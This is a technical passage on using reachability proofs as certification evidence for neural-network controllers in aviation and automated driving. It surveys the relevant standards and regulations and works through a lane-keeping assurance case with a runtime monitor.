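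Even a check on outputs alone can find a serious fault. Cofer describes such a check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier proved that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Aviation's formal methods supplement and its unfinished standard

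Aviation has had rules for using proofs about conventional software since 2011, when its standards committees published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. DO-333 allows mathematical analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the applicant must state and justify every assumption. According to Collins Aerospace (2019), such analysis makes "some, but not all" testing unnecessary.

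An applicant using a reachability proof could list the disturbance bound among the proof's assumptions and justify it with measurements. If a verifier replaces tests, the applicant must also qualify the verifier. This is an obstacle for research software, since some tools in the 2026 network verification competition reported networks as unsafe without a valid counterexample. DO-333 does not solve the traceability problem, because it still assumes that engineers can connect requirements to code.

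SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that should fill part of this gap. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee had earlier aimed for June, and its first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

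The first issue of the standard will cover networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in operation, up to level C. Engineers cannot use it if their hazard analysis calls for level A or B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The draft discusses formal methods, which are the subject of an episode in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) video series.

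The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue. The committee is preparing a separate analysis of where the first issue falls short for controllers trained this way, and EUROCAE expects to publish that analysis by 30 June 2027. These controllers therefore have no industry standard for their development, however strong the proof about their behaviour.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

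The FAA has not proposed a general rule for learned systems. It prefers to learn from individual applications, starting with ones whose failure would do little harm. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the FAA accepts that assurance for learned systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

When an application raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant agree on the answer in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approved issue paper for a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, using a small network in place of a heavy calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the network does not control the aircraft directly. The function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the data, the training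 and the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence.

This is a precedent for approving a neural network, but only a weak one for accepting reachability analysis as evidence. It shows that the FAA will accept new kinds of evidence within its existing process, and an applicant could propose a reachability proof in the same way.

The FAA may find a reachability proof easier to use than European-style process evidence, because the proof is about the finished network. The agency has criticized the draft ED-324 for concentrating on how developers work instead. Its own list of characteristics to measure includes the network's precision, expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input and behaviour outside the operational design domain. Most of these, however, describe outputs or averages rather than the motion of an aircraft.

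In research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE also apply Overarching Properties, an approach to assurance based more on argument, to a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. An applicant has to show that the stated intent is right, that the system fulfils it and that anything else the system does is harmless enough. A reachability proof could support the second claim, but much of the first would need other evidence because the intent includes the definition of "unsafe". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

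### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping is binding for approvals in the countries that apply it. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. The manufacturer must submit its safety concept for assessment, and the approval authority or its technical service tests the car on a track and on the road.

The original text contains something close to a reachability calculation. If another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

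v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. That is 3.5 metres for a delay of 0.35 seconds, plus 8.3 metres for braking at 6 m/s². In other words, the formula gives the edge of a backward reachable tube for one manoeuvre.

The regulation also fixes the disturbance, because the duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation does not require a formal proof, but a manufacturer could use reachability analysis to show that its car meets the limit at every closing speed, not only those in the test programme. If a downhill slope cuts the car's net braking to 5 m/s², however, the car needs 13.5 metres, so even this simple requirement depends on an assumption about the road.

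In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote scheduled for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring in service. Its legal effect depends on that vote and on which countries apply the regulation.

Voluntary standards fill in much of the detail:

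- ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, for example because a sensor has limits or the software misjudges a situation. Developers must reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and the unknown ones. A reachability proof can cover a known scenario thoroughly, but it cannot reveal a disturbance that nobody thought to include.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw.
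- UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product. It leaves the choice of methods to the developer, so a proof is welcome but not necessary. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case has become false.

ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, recommends formal verification for software units at the two highest integrity levels. Like the aviation guidance, this recommendation was written for conventional code.

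| Legal force | Documents | Possible role for a reachability proof |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | UN Regulation 157 | supports the required tests and assessment |
| Proposed rule | NPA 2025-07 | system verification, but not at levels A and B at first |
| Guidance | EASA's concept papers, the FAA's roadmap | agreed with the authority in each project |
| Published voluntary standards | DO-333, ISO/IEC 24029-2, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | optional evidence, with justified assumptions |
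| Draft voluntary standard | ED-324/ARP6983 | learned components up to level C, without reinforcement learning |

### An assurance case for lane keeping

The lane-keeping car illustrates how a proof fits into such a case. A learned network now proposes a sideways shift ten times a second, and a monitor checks each proposal. The case's top claim is that the car does not cross the lane marking on dry motorways in moderate wind.

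The tyres still meet the marking at an offset of 42 cm. Because the operational design domain excludes strong winds, the designers assume a push of at most 18 cm per step instead of 20 cm. They also assume the camera misreads the offset by at most 4 cm. The fallback controller halves the measured offset.

If the car starts within 40 cm of the centre, the fallback keeps it there, so this strip is invariant. Halving the offset leaves at most 20 cm, the camera error adds at most 2 cm and the push adds at most 18 cm, so the new offset is at most 40 cm.

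The monitor must keep the network from taking the car out of this strip. If the camera reads m and the network proposes a shift u, the next true offset lies within 4 + 18 = 22 cm of m + u. The monitor therefore accepts the proposal only if m + u is within 18 cm of the centre. When the camera reads 10 cm to the right, the network may steer 5 cm further right, because the offset cannot then exceed 37 cm. If the network proposes 15 cm further right, the fallback takes over.

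The evidence column marks what kind of support each claim has.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it | Monitoring in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fallback keeps the car within 40 cm of the centre | **Reachability:** invariant strip | claims 3, 4 and 5 hold | an offset beyond 40 cm with the fallback active | record offsets with an independent position sensor |
| 2. The monitor accepts only commands that keep the car in the strip | **Reachability:** one-step calculation; **tests** of the code and its timing | claims 3, 4 and 5 hold, and each check finishes on time | a late check or a software error | a timer that triggers the fallback |
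| 3. Pushes stay within 18 cm per step | **Measurements:** drives on the intended roads | the drives resemble later service | a crosswind on a bridge, the wake of a lorry | compare predicted and measured motion |
| 4. The camera error stays within 4 cm | **Tests** against surveyed positions | the tests include every permitted kind of light and marking | low sun, worn paint, old markings | compare with a map or a second sensor |
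| 5. The car shifts by the commanded amount | **Tests** on a track; **measurements** of grip | the road is dry and the steering is healthy | ice, a worn actuator | check wheel slip and steering response |
| 6. Staying off the marking is the right goal | **Process:** hazard analysis | another function handles obstacles and roadworks | a blocked lane, a child in the road | review incidents and near misses |
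| 7. The onboard software matches the analysed version | **Process:** version control; **tests** on the onboard computer | the build tools work correctly | a wrong build, a rounding difference | check the version at every start |
| 8. The car leaves automated mode safely when conditions worsen | **Tests** of handover and stopping | conditions worsen slowly enough to react | a sudden storm, an inattentive driver | log every exit and its cause |

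Reachability analysis supports claims 1 and 2, but measurements and tests must support the assumptions behind both. The car's designers could add a third reachability result under claim 8 by calculating the car's stopping distance.

The monitoring for claim 3 is less reliable than the table suggests. The software predicts the next offset as m + u and compares it with the next camera reading. The difference includes the push and the errors in two readings. Together those errors can contribute up to 8 cm, so a push of only 18 cm can produce a difference of 26 cm.

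If the alarm sounds only above 26 cm, it never goes off while the assumptions hold, but it can miss any push up to 34 cm. A push of just over 20 cm is enough to take a badly placed car over the marking. Lowering the threshold to 10 cm catches every push above 18 cm, but harmless pushes of just over 2 cm can then set off the alarm. A better position sensor would narrow this range.

A constant camera error is worse, because it cancels out in the comparison. If roadworks have left an old lane marking 60 cm to the side and the camera follows it, the network, monitor and fallback all use the same wrong offset, and the car can drive over the real marking while every check passes. Only an independent source, such as a precise map or a sensor that does not rely on the paint, would reveal the error. The 4 cm limit should therefore have at least as much evidence behind it as the 18 cm one.

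The evidence for claim 3 also has a statistical limit. If engineers record 1,000 independent drives and no push exceeds 18 cm, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar drives would contain a larger push. In a fleet that makes a million such drives a year, there could still be nearly 3,000 in which the proof does not apply. The engineers also have to estimate in how many of those the car would cross the marking.

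After retraining the network, the developers can keep the calculations for claims 1 and 2 but must recheck claim 3, because the new network might drive closer to lorries and be pushed harder.
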